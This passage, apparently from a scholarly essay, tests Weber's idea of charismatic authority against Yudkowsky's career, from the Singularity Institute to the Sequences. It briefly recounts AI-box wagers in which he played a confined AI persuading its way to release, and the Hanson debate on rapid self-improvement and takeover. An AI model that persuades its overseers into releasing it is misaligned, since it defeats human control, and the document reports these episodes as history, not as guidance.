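The other New Year document, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), was more practical and set out a route to a seed AI. Programmers would write a new programming language called Flare, and then Aicore, an open-source architecture for AI programs that volunteers would develop as they had developed Linux. Companies would adopt Aicore because it made software cheaper to write and debug, and their spending would fund further development. Finally, a dedicated team would build the seed AI and run it on rented supercomputers. Yudkowsky set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005, though he did not consider these the most likely dates. He thought that nanotechnology, the engineering of materials atom by atom, would soon make possible a war that could destroy humanity, so the AI had to come first.

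For this he needed donors, writers and exceptional programmers. He estimated that at least 1,000 people had to read an article to produce one helpful singularitarian, or perhaps a tenth as many if they already liked futuristic ideas. He planned magazine articles to introduce the subject gently, websites that went further, and long documents that presented his ideas in full. Articles could leave out the most shocking parts, but singularitarians were never to write anything they did not believe, and readers who went on to the long documents should not feel they had been lied to. Anyone with a web browser could read Yudkowsky's long documents, unlike the secret inner teachings of some sects that also reveal their doctrine in stages.

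Yudkowsky also discussed who should decide how to program the final AI. "Well, me, of course", he joked, and then said it should be whoever knew most about the AI, an answer he thought did not depend on who was asking. He added that finding a replacement for himself was one of his lifelong ambitions. He did not want the institute's board or a vote of singularitarians to decide, because he regarded the decisions as engineering. His rule would transfer authority to anyone who understood the design better than he did, but he had written the design, so for the time being the authority was his.

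The later papers invited less devotion and more criticism. The Singularity Institute's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), which is nearly book-length, gave the background to a set of guidelines for people building AI, and the institute asked academics and futurists to comment on it. The endorsements before the preface include one by Goertzel, then chief technology officer of Webmind, and one by Eric Drexler, the chairman of Foresight, whose book *Engines of Creation* had made nanotechnology famous. Within a year of its founding, the institute was gaining some credibility from better-known people.

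In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed, roughly, that a Friendly AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and act where their wishes converged. He opened by saying that the information was current as of May 2004 and should not become "dreadfully obsolete" until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight. An update reported that it had taken two days. The joke would be an odd one for someone who wanted readers to accept the theory on his word.

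### SL4

The founding papers are mostly evidence about Yudkowsky, but Weber's definition depends on how followers regard the leader. In *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, an undated guide for newcomers from the list's early years, Gordon Worley answered the question of whether there were any famous singularitarians by saying that "our elite are ideas", such as Friendly AI, and not people like Yudkowsky, Goertzel or himself. He called the Principles just Yudkowsky's ideas about how singularitarians should be, although elsewhere he joked that almost all singularitarians had the qualities they described, or ought to. He advised people who wondered whether to trust the group to read about the ideas and judge whether they were valid. Worley clearly stated that influence should come from ideas rather than people, but this norm was harder to follow, and he himself sent readers to Yudkowsky's website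 for the details.

*My Recollection of How This All Got Started* is a memoir by someone who was on the Extropians list in the late 1990s and followed Yudkowsky to SL4. The new list took its name from his scale of "shock levels", which ranked future technologies by how far they exceeded what most people could think about coherently. Members argued over whether a general AI would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky gave many arguments that it would be dangerous, and the writer "was eventually convinced", though some others never were. The writer also came round to Yudkowsky's enthusiasm for Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, after studying information theory and thermodynamics. These are clear cases of influence rather than deference to a perceived gift, because the writer agreed only after hearing arguments or studying the subject.

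Other parts of the memoir fit Weber's account better. The writer recalls that as the idea of Friendly AI became clearer, it also became clearer that "we were all too stupid to help". Yudkowsky once became so frustrated with the writer's attempts at Bayesian reasoning that he wrote a guide to Bayes' theorem. When he stopped visiting the group's chat channel, it died away, and the community seemed to be in a lull. In a reply to a comment, the writer describes a period many years later when members could no longer rely on Yudkowsky to lead them and had to start leading themselves.

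The group had a leader, and members felt far below him. But Weber's charismatic gift is something ordinary people cannot acquire. The memoirist thought the members had the intelligence but did not know how to think well, and Yudkowsky responded to a failing pupil by writing a tutorial, which makes sense only if he thought other people could learn. The lull after he left is ambiguous, since any discussion group suffers when its most prolific member leaves. This account also rests on one person's memory, written in a joking tone some twenty years later.

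### The call

The institute's recruiting page, *So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer*, is the text closest to Weber's idea of a call. *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017), a blog post that reproduces parts of the page, dates it to 2003. Yudkowsky wrote that there might be a limited number of places for "nongeniuses" and that competition for those places would be very tight. He was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful", but would not hold one against an applicant. He said that he had written much of the page to scare people away, and that the people he would eventually hire had not needed to read all of it because a hint had been enough for them.

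The page also contained an argument for being so selective, which Ben Garfinkel (2022) quotes at length in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. The argument was that a deeper theory of AI would save time and allow a smaller team, but its members would have to be brilliant. Yudkowsky was now planning to use a successor to the theory in his 2002 draft paper, "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence." He knew people who had understood the paper on the first try and could fill in gaps from a few hints, but he thought even they lacked the ability to work on an AI project.

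In some respects this matches Weber's description, since the leader looks for a gift, degrees do not count, and the chosen few recognise themselves. But Yudkowsky also named ordinary requirements, such as programming experience and sustained, reliable output. After LessWrong opened in 2009, a user there suggested recruiting from Google, Intel, IBM and the American military research agency DARPA. Yudkowsky answered that this was "not nearly high-end enough" and that he wanted people who had excelled at the international mathematics and programming olympiads, or other young stars. Since nobody yet had the professional skills he needed, he looked for proof that candidates were talented and could learn quickly. An olympiad medal is also a credential, awarded by a jury independent of the Singularity Institute. He distinguished his own programming team from other jobs at the institute, for which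 applicants could write to a colleague.

*Yudkowsky and MIRI* recounts the blogger's conversations with machine learning researchers about the risks of superintelligence. One researcher cited the page as an example of something a crank had clearly written. This researcher had a very low opinion of Yudkowsky and everything associated with him, including effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The blogger admitted to first taking the page for a parody. When asked about the page in 2017, Yudkowsky said his attitude was closer to that of a scientist looking back on an old paper than to that of someone retracting one.

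This is one researcher's opinion, reported second-hand fourteen years later, but it does show how the page hurt his reputation. Readers with doctorates had little reason to take its contempt for doctorates as wit, though people who already admired his papers could. However, calling him a crank is a judgement about his competence, and it doesn't show whether his admirers were devoted to him or merely persuaded by him.

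As the memoirist remembers it, the call had little success on SL4. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the list that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to write a book on rationality that would attract them. The institute found its director, Tyler Emerson, in March 2004. Michael Anissimov became advocacy director in April, and Christian Rovner had been volunteer coordinator since 2002. These were named posts with ordinary duties, which Weber's pure type lacks.

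### Who paid

Brian and Sabine Atkins supported the institute in its first years. It began accepting donations in April 2001, after it obtained tax-exempt status. In the Plan, Yudkowsky had already estimated what different amounts of money would buy, but he warned that even the order of magnitude of his figures was a guess.

| Planned stage | Money | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | $1,000 to $12,000 at the start | Legal work to obtain nonprofit status |
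| Short term | About $100,000 to $1 million | One or two projects, with at least two full-time developers, one of them Yudkowsky |
| Middle term | About $10 million | Development teams, writers, conventions and central offices |
| Long term | $100 million to $1 billion or more | The seed AI, cognitive science research, mass publicity and offices in Silicon Valley |

The institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. That December, Peter Thiel offered to match donations up to $100,000, and by 19 February 2006 donors had given enough to secure the full match, according to Timelines. With Thiel's contribution, the drive brought in at least $200,000, which was still short-term money on Yudkowsky's scale. Thiel joined the institute's board of advisors six days before the drive ended, and he or his foundation remained an important source of funds until 2015.

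Yudkowsky thought about money as an ordinary charity founder would, without the contempt for a regular income that Weber saw in pure charisma. He wrote that full-time contributors should receive a salary if the institute could afford one, that people did not have to suffer to prove their altruism, and that demanding hard sacrifices from volunteers used up their willpower. He considered working toward the singularity as valid a job as running a factory. He expected most of the money to come from a few rich people and saw no point in paid memberships.

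The donors' motives are harder to determine. In 2000 the institute's programme was mostly Yudkowsky's own theory, so any gift to the programme also supported him. Supporting the institute became somewhat more distinct from supporting Yudkowsky as it grew. Dmitriy Myshkin led the work on Flare, and by 2006 the institute had a director and an advocacy office and was preparing an annual conference. A donor who wanted to support only Yudkowsky could have given him the money directly, but without the tax deduction.

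### Plans and forecasts that failed

Weber's leader has to supply proof, but the institute's early projects produced very little. The institute formally launched Flare in July 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. Yudkowsky had abandoned the plan for an open-source AI industry even earlier. On 1 September 2000, eight months after the Plan was published, he marked large parts of it as obsolete because he now thought a small private team could build the seed AI by itself, though nobody at the institute ever built one.

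In 2022 Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, drew up a list of Yudkowsky's failed or doubtful forecasts. Three of the items concern these years:

- In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and he expected it to lead to human extinction unless superintelligence came first.
- In 2001 the institute expected its own AI to exceed human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, and probably around 2008 or 2010.
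- Flare's documentation promised that programmers would solve problems in it that they could not realistically solve in any other language.

Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky tended to express dramatic views with too much confidence and that his record was at best fairly mixed. Garfinkel acknowledged that he had deliberately picked failures and that a fuller survey would make the record look better. He thought there was roughly an even chance that he would want to correct something in the post, and he noted that Yudkowsky was not asking anyone to defer to him. One of the forecasts was more cautious than its shortened version suggests, because the 2001 text calls its dates "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding.

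Yudkowsky had already responded to this kind of criticism in a comic dialogue. One character is scandalised by "a certain teenaged futurist" who wrote in 1999 that 2020 was the most realistic date for a seed AI to take off, and that a nanotechnological war would come before 2015. Yudkowsky replies that almost nobody in those circles attached probabilities to forecasts in 1999, and that it is unreasonable to hold a nineteen-year-old to standards he had not yet worked out. He credits his younger self with being wrong plainly enough to notice, whereas a more dignified forecaster would have given a wide range of dates to avoid being clearly wrong.

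Yudkowsky's youth is a fair excuse for the errors. Garfinkel acknowledged it, but thought the old forecast about nanotechnology was still informative because it resembled Yudkowsky's later one about AI. In both cases Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that a new technology would soon bring catastrophe. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that people who break new ground will have mixed records, and that many people have no failures only because they never made a large claim. Garfinkel answered that someone can be an unusually original thinker without his probabilities deserving unusual weight. That answer seems right. The wrong dates did little harm to someone who read Yudkowsky in 2001 for new arguments, but a good deal to anyone who had planned her life around 2010.

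Most members seem not to have relied on Yudkowsky's dates. In the FAQ, Worley wrote that singularitarians gave answers anywhere between the present and about 2030, so a member could reject Yudkowsky's guess and still accept everything else. The forecasts for 2010 also had not yet failed in 2006. But readers could already see that one design after another had been abandoned without producing a program, and some of them eventually complained. In the same LessWrong discussion about recruiting, a critic demanded to see the mathematics and the code. Yudkowsky replied that the "Levels of Organization" theory was "out the window, of course" and that he could not yet sit down and write a Friendly AI. The critic, who had become abusive, got a hostile reception, but another user agreed with part of the complaint, writing that Yudkowsky was a brilliant blogger and that there was no evidence he had done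 anything else of value. People were noticing the failures and telling him so directly, which suggests ordinary trust more than devotion.

Two role-play wagers in 2002 are the best candidate for what Weber called a sign. Yudkowsky played an AI seeking release from confinement and won both times. He withheld the transcripts, so others could marvel at the result but could not check how he had argued.

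### The change of mind

Yudkowsky's most important failure was his early belief that a superintelligence would be good of its own accord. He reasoned that if moral truths exist, a mind much cleverer than ours would discover and act on them, and if none exist, nothing is really at stake. Either way, the right course was to build the machine as quickly as possible. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, he wrote that he had once been sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical, and he still called this "probably true". He even suggested that a superintelligence that exterminated humanity might be a goal all of humanity could share, since dying in the creation of something better was less pointless than dying of old age. He also opposed any attempt to ban or regulate nanotechnology, partly because he thought laws against AI would follow.

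Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky came to accept what his circle later called orthogonality, and no longer expected a superintelligence to follow human morality of its own accord. The institute had set out to build a seed AI before anyone built nanotechnological weapons, but he now thought a seed AI with the wrong goals would be just as deadly as those weapons.

Yudkowsky does not appear to have lost the support of people who had joined to hasten the singularity, though a reversal this large could easily have driven them away. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* presents the danger of AI as a question that SL4 argued about for years, with Yudkowsky persuading some members and not others. It does not suggest that anyone felt betrayed. The change may even have strengthened his position. He had been one of several people with a design for a general AI, and Goertzel also had a company,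 but Yudkowsky had written most of the existing work on how to make such an AI safe.

Some readers later gave Yudkowsky credit for admitting the mistake. In the 2022 discussion, one defender argued that critics could find these opinions only because he had been honest enough to write them down and disown them. Garfinkel was less impressed. Yudkowsky had described his early errors mostly in his later blogging, and as Garfinkel remembered those accounts, they explained why Yudkowsky had been slow to see the danger of AI but not why his predicted dates had been wrong.

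Yudkowsky told readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name. Because he disowned these early papers, they did not become a canon, and anyone who joined in 2006 had to learn his views from newer writing.

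## The Sequences, 2006 to 2009

Yudkowsky began posting on Overcoming Bias in November 2006. For more than two years he posted almost daily, usually on one idea at a time, and he grouped posts on the same theme into what he called sequences. He posted at least six of the essays between 27 September and 6 October 2008. By 2009, when he moved them to LessWrong, there were several hundred, on cognitive biases, evolution, the meaning of words, quantum physics, ethics and AI. Readers called the whole collection the Sequences.

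Much of the Sequences teaches Bayes' theorem as a standard for ordinary reasoning. Yudkowsky later gave Horgan an example. Mormons learn to expect a burning sensation in the heart as a sign that the Book of Mormon is true. Yudkowsky set the initial odds against the book at a billion to one, then asked how often people who expected the feeling would have it even if the book were false. He gave no figure, but suppose it is one in ten, and that everyone would have the feeling if the book were true. Having the feeling then improves the book's odds tenfold, to a hundred million to one against. A reader who thinks the initial odds are unfair can redo the calculation with different ones.

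### How blog posts became required reading

Yudkowsky wrote each essay for people who had read the earlier ones. *Above-Average AI Scientists*, for example, opens by naming two posts it follows, and he linked to it from six later posts before the end of 2008. Commenters were still linking to it in August 2025.

The essays also gave the community a vocabulary. In a "happy death spiral", people praise an idea so much that each compliment makes the next one seem reasonable. "Evaporative cooling" occurs when a group's moderate members leave after a disappointment and only the zealots remain. "Inferential distance" is the number of steps of argument needed to get from what a listener already accepts to what a speaker believes. At the end of *Cultish Countercultishness*, an essay from December 2007, Yudkowsky warned readers not to explain its ideas in one breath to someone who asked whether their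 group was a cult, because the listener would lack the intermediate steps and take the explanation as an admission that it was.

Newcomers to LessWrong who raised a familiar objection were often told to "read the Sequences", and inferential distance is also the best defence of that reply. If an essay already covers a step that the objection depends on, sending the newcomer to that essay saves everyone time. But the entire collection is much longer. LessWrong estimates that *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* takes seven minutes to read, and three hundred essays of that length would take 35 hours. Someone with a sound objection would have to read for most of a working week before anyone had to answer her.

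Members later reread the old posts in their original order, and by September 2012 they had reached those of September 2008. For each one, a volunteer posted a link, a short summary and a new comment thread, as in *[SEQ RERUN] Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality*. Readers used these threads to discuss and disagree, although the schedule looks rather like a church's timetable for reading its scriptures. They had argued under the original posts too. In LessWrong's listing of one sequence, *Science and Rationality* (2017), the most-commented essay has 190 comments but a score of only 60 points from readers' votes, less than half that of the highest-scoring essay.

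A canon in Weber's sense also has recognised interpreters, and the Sequences had none. In most respects they were closer to a textbook, with a set order and later chapters that depended on earlier ones. But a university department replaces its textbooks, whereas LessWrong kept these essays and eventually arranged them as a book. Readers who came to learn about probability also got the sole author's opinion of his colleagues' intelligence and his view of a live dispute in physics, presented with the same confidence as a theorem, which a probability textbook would not usually include.

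### Ranking minds

In *The Level Above Mine*, from September 2008, Yudkowsky describes lending a friend a book by E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who championed Bayesian probability. The friend said Jaynes was like a thousand-year-old vampire, since vampires in fantasy novels grow more powerful with age. Yudkowsky asked whether he gave the same impression, and the friend, a little awkwardly, said no. Yudkowsky also asked Marcello Herreshoff, who knew him well, whether anyone had struck Herreshoff as substantially more intelligent by nature than Yudkowsky. Herreshoff named the mathematician John Conway.

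Yudkowsky considered several explanations for the gap he saw between himself and Conway. He might not yet have mastered any subject as thoroughly as Conway had mastered his, or Conway's brain might be specialised for different work. Or he might simply be less intelligent than Conway in every respect, in which case a young Conway who learned the basics would quickly solve the problems that had occupied Yudkowsky for years. He wrote that a major reason he blogged was that he hoped some younger reader would overtake him.

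A leader who relied on a unique gift would be unlikely to name people who outranked him, as Yudkowsky did. But Jaynes was dead, Conway was not working on Friendly AI, and Yudkowsky thought his own subject harder than Jaynes's, so neither man was a rival for his readers' attention. The essay also treats native talent as a limit on what study can achieve. Such talent is close to the gift in Weber's definition, except that Yudkowsky thought other people had it too and was unsure whether he had enough.

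Readers' replies are more relevant to that definition. One commenter, who had never been in contact with Yudkowsky, called him "inhumanly genius". Another, who claimed to know Minsky and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, still thought Yudkowsky was the brightest. Others placed him among the top twenty people they had met, or at roughly their own level, and Hanson told him that his faith in mathematics was misplaced. So a few readers credited him with something close to a superhuman gift from his writing alone, while others in the same thread openly rated him lower.

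*Above-Average AI Scientists* is less modest. Yudkowsky recalls struggling to explain to a volunteer for Friendly AI work that the man "didn't have a hope". The volunteer replied that if someone with a master's degree in chemistry was not intelligent enough, Yudkowsky would have little luck finding help. Yudkowsky also describes the head of a funded corporate project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with human-like breadth of ability. This man had better academic credentials than Yudkowsky, more experience and far more computing power, but Yudkowsky learned over lunch that he was a creationist.

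Besides the anecdote about the creationist, the essay argues that brilliant people such as John McCarthy worked on general intelligence in the early days of AI because nobody knew how hard it was. By 2008, researchers as able as Norvig understood the difficulty and had moved to narrower problems, so work on general intelligence mostly attracted people who did not understand it. Yudkowsky ranked those who attended AGI conferences as above-average scientists, below the leading names in mainstream AI. A reader could test the claim about who the field attracted by looking at who had entered and left it, but the ranking rested on Yudkowsky's impressions of people he had met and of their websites.

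Yudkowsky also wrote that people have difficulty telling apart the levels above their own. There is some truth in this, since a beginner cannot distinguish a good chess player from a great one. But it means that readers who saw nothing special in his judgement could conclude that the fault was their own. This is the closest the essays come to charismatic recognition, because they treat a reader's failure to see the gift as evidence against the reader.

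Some readers rejected that conclusion. One argued that most progress comes from small improvements, so fifty people just bright enough for a master's degree in chemistry were worth far more than one atheist with Yudkowsky's intelligence. Another answered that the best programmers and mathematicians might well be fifty times as productive as the weakest. A third warned Yudkowsky not to annoy "the drooling masses", because he might need them. But one reader quoted his sentence about the consequences of AI reaching to the end of the stars, said that it gave him goose bumps, and asked whether Yudkowsky intended the effect. This is what Weber's charisma of rhetoric would look like, although the size of the subject moved the reader as much as Yudkowsky did.

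Horgan's remark about "the arrogance of the autodidact" fits these essays well. He also wrote that one of Yudkowsky's essays helped him understand Bayes' theorem, or gave him the illusion of understanding it. So a reader who rejected Yudkowsky's conclusions about machines could still enjoy the essays' style and learn some mathematics from them.

### Science or Bayes

In the spring of 2008 Yudkowsky spent weeks explaining quantum mechanics on a blog about human bias. He presented the many-worlds interpretation as a case where probability theory and scientific procedure gave different answers. In *The Dilemma: Science or Bayes?* he wrote that one of his motives was to have a very clear example of such a conflict for when it came time "to break your allegiance to Science".

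Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a wave function, which can combine several states at once in what physicists call a superposition. On one common account, the wave function collapses to a single outcome when someone measures it. On the many-worlds interpretation it never collapses, and every outcome occurs, each in a separate world. Quanta Magazine explains that measurements do not strictly create these worlds but only separate them. Yudkowsky's case for the interpretation, in *Many Worlds, One Best Guess*, has four main steps:

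1. Simple laws describe everything physicists have measured at small scales, including photons that a half-silvered mirror both reflects and lets through.
2. Physicists have confirmed superposition in steadily larger objects and have found no size at which the laws fail.
3. If the laws hold at every size, a detector that registers the photon enters a superposition too, and so does the person who reads it. Each version of her sees one result, because the two versions differ in so many particles that they have practically no effect on each other.
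4. The other worlds therefore follow from laws that physicists already accept. Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories, counts the length of the laws and not the number of objects they imply, and collapse is an additional law.

Yudkowsky also gives an argument against any theory with a single world. He considers two entangled photons that always give opposite results when two experimenters measure them at the same angle. If the second experimenter turns her detector by 20°, the chance that the results match is sin² 20°, or about 11.7% (Yudkowsky gives 11.6%). If only one result of the first measurement is real, he argues, the second photon's chance of giving that same result drops from 50% to 11.7% at once, even if the photons are light-years apart. Bell's theorem rules out the explanation that the photons carried their results with them from the start. So unless both results of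 the first measurement occur, something has to travel faster than light, which relativity forbids.

A reader can check nearly all of this without trusting Yudkowsky. Any calculator gives the sine, textbooks explain Bell's theorem, and the third step follows from the first two if the laws hold at every size. Anyone who accepts the conclusion for these reasons has been influenced by him, in Weber's sense, but does not owe him obedience.

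She can also find the weak point. The second measurement has two possible outcomes, so if she counts one version of the experimenter for each, the chance of a match should be 50%. The 11.7% figure comes from the Born rule, which converts a wave function into probabilities, and Yudkowsky admits there is "no known reason" for it. He mentions several proposals for deriving it, including one by Hanson, and allows that a new fundamental law might be involved. If many-worlds needs such a law, it is less simple than step 4 suggests. It may still be the best guess, but the argument does not support Yudkowsky's claim that "the debate should already be over".

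Others said so too. *Debugging the Quantum Physics Sequence*, posted on LessWrong itself by someone who had studied the subject and complained from the beginning, objects above all to the claim that many-worlds is obviously correct. It accuses Yudkowsky of reducing a wide debate to a choice between many-worlds and collapse. Scott Alexander defended Yudkowsky's attitude to science in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* (2015), but granted that the complaint about quantum mechanics was potentially the strongest of the four he was answering. He found Yudkowsky "overconfident as heck a lot of the time" and had told him so, and Yudkowsky had pointed him to an essay about confidence.

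The general lesson Yudkowsky drew from the example is more important for his authority than the physics. The accepted rule is that a new theory has to make a new prediction that an experiment confirms. Many-worlds seems to make no new predictions, so physicists who ignore it are following the rule. Yudkowsky concluded that the rule was wrong. *The Dilemma* asks readers whether they will give their allegiance to Science or to Bayes, and warns that anyone who tries to avoid the choice will "get shot down in future essays".

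Yudkowsky did not invent the new rule, which is a theorem, though setting it against a received one sounds like Weber's leader. He also presented the case for the old rule fairly. *Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality* begins with a comparison by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had noticed that libertarianism and many-worlds both start from premises most educated people accept and end in conclusions most of them reject. Yudkowsky saw a deeper resemblance between libertarianism and science. In his view, both are based on distrust of reasonable-sounding arguments and are attempts to build systems more trustworthy than the people in them. Science does not rely on anyone being wise. Scientists are stubbornly attached to their own theories, so its rules let them win if they risk a prediction and it comes true.

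He ends by asking whether readers will go on believing in collapse, "Or do you think you're smarter than that?" The question is flattering and slightly menacing, but the method he had in mind is an ideal that readers cannot apply exactly. Solomonoff induction weighs every possible hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it, and no real computer can carry it out, so people have to estimate. During the later rereading, a commenter on the same essay asked how anyone could be sure that such a calculation was not just "different armchair reasoning". Without an experiment or an exact calculation, a reader who cannot judge the estimate herself has to trust whoever made it. So although the rule frees her from the authority of scientific institutions, it may leave her more dependent on the person who taught it to her.

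The reader whose comment opens *The Dilemma* had noticed something like this. He found the case for many-worlds perfectly logical, but was "suspicious of myself for believing the first believable explanation I met". Yudkowsky replied that he was very glad to see the comment. A less guarded comment on *Why Quantum*, another post in the series, calls the blog the best on the internet and suggests that some of Yudkowsky's critics envied him for doing so well outside academia.

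### The story of his own mistake

Yudkowsky dated the end of his early optimism about AI to late 2002. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes the moment he saw what his old designs would have done if they had worked. He had once persuaded another would-be AI builder to take safety seriously, who then lamented that he had almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky thought that saying this about himself would be too proud, because it would confirm his own importance. He also rejected the excuse that he had endangered nobody because he had no working code, since he had fully intended to write some.

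He concluded from the experience that someone can follow the procedures of science, be on the best team available and have good arguments for taking a risk, and the risk can still kill everyone. He thought the only safe course would have been to refuse to proceed until he knew it was safe. He added that an AI researcher lost a great deal of status by saying "I'm not ready to write code", and that his training as a rationalist began when he understood all this.

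The essay resembles a conversion story, and such a confession can increase a writer's authority. Yudkowsky's old mistake becomes a qualification, because he has seen the danger and other researchers are "still ignorant of the rules". Some commenters were impressed, and one congratulated him on his growth. A reader named Cormac asked how much Yudkowsky's past failures had reduced his confidence in his present thinking, and said he still wrote like someone who had never admitted a failure.

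Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, disagreed about strategy. He thought that anyone who worked on safety without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected safety to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that finished the safety work first was unlikely to be the first to build one. Another reader answered that there was no point in arriving faster at a bad outcome. A much harsher critic called the whole approach "batty as hell" and compared Yudkowsky to someone who plans to write the Great American Novel by thinking about novels all his life. This critic added that a position can't be publicly proved wrong if it never produces anything testable. Without testable results, Yudkowsky also couldn't offer Weber's proof, so whatever standing he had with these readers came from the essays.

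### Warnings against discipleship

In December 2007 Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays on how groups stop thinking. In *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult*, he argued that a group with an unusual goal drifts toward cultishness by default, as food spoils in a refrigerator without electricity, even if the goal is noble and the members are ordinary people. He thought the useful question was how much cultishness a group had and where. He applied this to science, asking whether journals favour papers by well-known authors and how well anonymous review prevents it. He added that calling the great idea "rationality" would not protect a group.

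Yudkowsky's example of a group that praised reason and went wrong was the circle around the novelist Ayn Rand. *Guardians of Ayn Rand* opens with a passage by the sceptic Michael Shermer, who called the circle the unlikeliest cult in history. A later commenter on *In Defense of Ayn Rand* identified the essay's central point as the "closed system", the view held by some of Rand's followers that her philosophy was complete and that nobody could add to it after her. This is almost exactly Weber's closed canon, and Yudkowsky warned readers about it while writing several hundred essays of his own.

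*Cultish Countercultishness* deals with people who nervously ask, "This isn't a cult, is it?" Yudkowsky objected that cults are not a distinct kind of group, so someone who relaxes after finding one cult feature missing will stop watching for the others. He thought the nervousness usually came from a fear of looking odd to one's friends, since people rarely ask the same question at a political rally. Real cults use that fear too, because once a recruit has joined, the friends whose disapproval he dreads are the other members. Yudkowsky did consider some practices decisive, and saw no legitimate reason ever to deprive members of sleep or threaten dissenters with beatings. He told readers to examine a group's reasoning and "decide for yourself".

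He also wrote that a real "Evil Guru" would produce an elaborate argument for why his group was not a cult, and that nervous followers would gladly accept it. He felt that whenever he wrote about the subject, he was giving readers the reassurance he had told them not to seek. In *You're Calling Who A Cult Leader?*, from March 2009, he admitted that he could not tell whether his long-time readers agreed with him because he made sense or because he had developed "creepy mind-control powers". He had become less worried after seeing people make the same accusation against Paul Graham, who ran a programme for start-up companies. According to a later summary of the essay, some of the accusers compared the founders' long hours to the sleep deprivation that cults use.

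The warnings are weak evidence of Yudkowsky's intentions. If a sincere teacher would write such essays half the time and a manipulative one a quarter of the time, the essays double the odds that he was sincere. But if manipulators use such disclaimers as often as he feared, the two rates are nearly equal and the essays are almost no evidence of sincerity.

Yudkowsky's warnings about cults probably made readers trust him more, since a man who describes the tricks of cult leaders seems unlikely to use them. But they also weakened any claim to obedience, because any reader could quote them against him. *In Defense of Ayn Rand* shows both effects. It complained that Yudkowsky had portrayed Rand unfairly, and was written partly because his essay belonged to the Sequences. The collection had enough prestige that an error in it seemed worth correcting, and a member could correct it in public on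 Yudkowsky's own site. The warnings therefore seem to have strengthened his influence while making authority in Weber's sense harder to exercise.

### The debate with Hanson

In November 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky began a long argument on Overcoming Bias about how quickly AI would improve itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for a sudden, very large increase in ability. The book has 27 chapters by Hanson, 25 by Yudkowsky and three by guests, not counting its postscript.

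Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. It keeps the improvements secret and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of success. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, his team dispersed, and the tools never made the team radically more productive. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few great ones, and asked why a small team of AIs should be different.

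Yudkowsky thought the difference was recursivity, his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. Engelbart's tools helped his team but did not redesign their brains. An AI that improved its own intelligence would be improving the thing that made the improvements. He thought this was why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson was not sure he understood the concept, and did not see why AIs should gain more from earlier successes than human teams with good tools.

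The two men also corrected each other's terms. Hanson had listed factors that let one competitor pull far ahead, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, and others that hold the leader back, such as information leaks. He called an innovation that let one firm dominate "unfriendly". Yudkowsky objected that he himself used the word for an AI's values and behaviour, and that Hanson seemed to have "very little familiarity with my positions at all". Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence. Yudkowsky then accepted every factor on the list and suggested more, many of which Hanson added.

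Hanson and Yudkowsky did not reach agreement. One of Hanson's last posts was called "What Core Argument?", and they debated again in person in 2011. The institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded published the whole exchange, including the posts in which Hanson found Yudkowsky's case unconvincing. A group that treated Yudkowsky's writing as revelation would probably not have published those posts.

Hanson was never Yudkowsky's follower, though. He had a university post and had started the blog, so his freedom to disagree shows little about whether a twenty-year-old newcomer felt free to do the same. When Yudkowsky moved to LessWrong in 2009, Hanson stayed at Overcoming Bias. People who joined afterwards read the Sequences on a site where no one else had standing comparable to Yudkowsky's.

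### Raw material for a cult

In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, in the magazine Asterisk, the essayist Ozy Brennan (2025) looked at what the Sequences had led some of those readers to expect. Brennan, who belongs to the community, interviewed ten people associated with small groups around it, some of which had become badly dysfunctional, as well as people who remembered the community's early years. Brennan estimated that perhaps half a dozen groups had held very strange beliefs. Some seem to have done no serious harm, but one has been linked to six violent deaths.

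Brennan argues that the Sequences implicitly promise that there is an art of thinking better, that their author has worked it out, and that anyone who learns it can solve their problems and join the small elite that will shape humanity's future. Brennan thinks this is untrue, and that the community has no mental techniques beyond those in an introductory statistics course and a good workbook on cognitive behavioural therapy. Several interviewees said the essays create "the raw material for a cult".

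The essays only partly support this reading. They suggest that a trained reasoner can outdo physicists on a question about physics, and that the future may depend on a few exceptional minds. But *Above-Average AI Scientists* tells most volunteers that they will not be among those minds. A reader who believed both claims about these minds could easily become desperate to qualify as one. Brennan describes people who were convinced that AI might end the world, could find no useful work on the problem, and attached themselves to any project that seemed likely to help.

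Brennan finds that Yudkowsky shows little interest in running a cult. He has kept his distance from the community's group houses and organisations, and many people in his circle argue with him. He advises people not to cut themselves off from others, and regularly asks almost nothing of his fans except that they read his fiction. Brennan is a sympathetic insider writing long after the essays appeared, but this judgement is consistent with the independence Yudkowsky had claimed for singularitarians in his founding papers.

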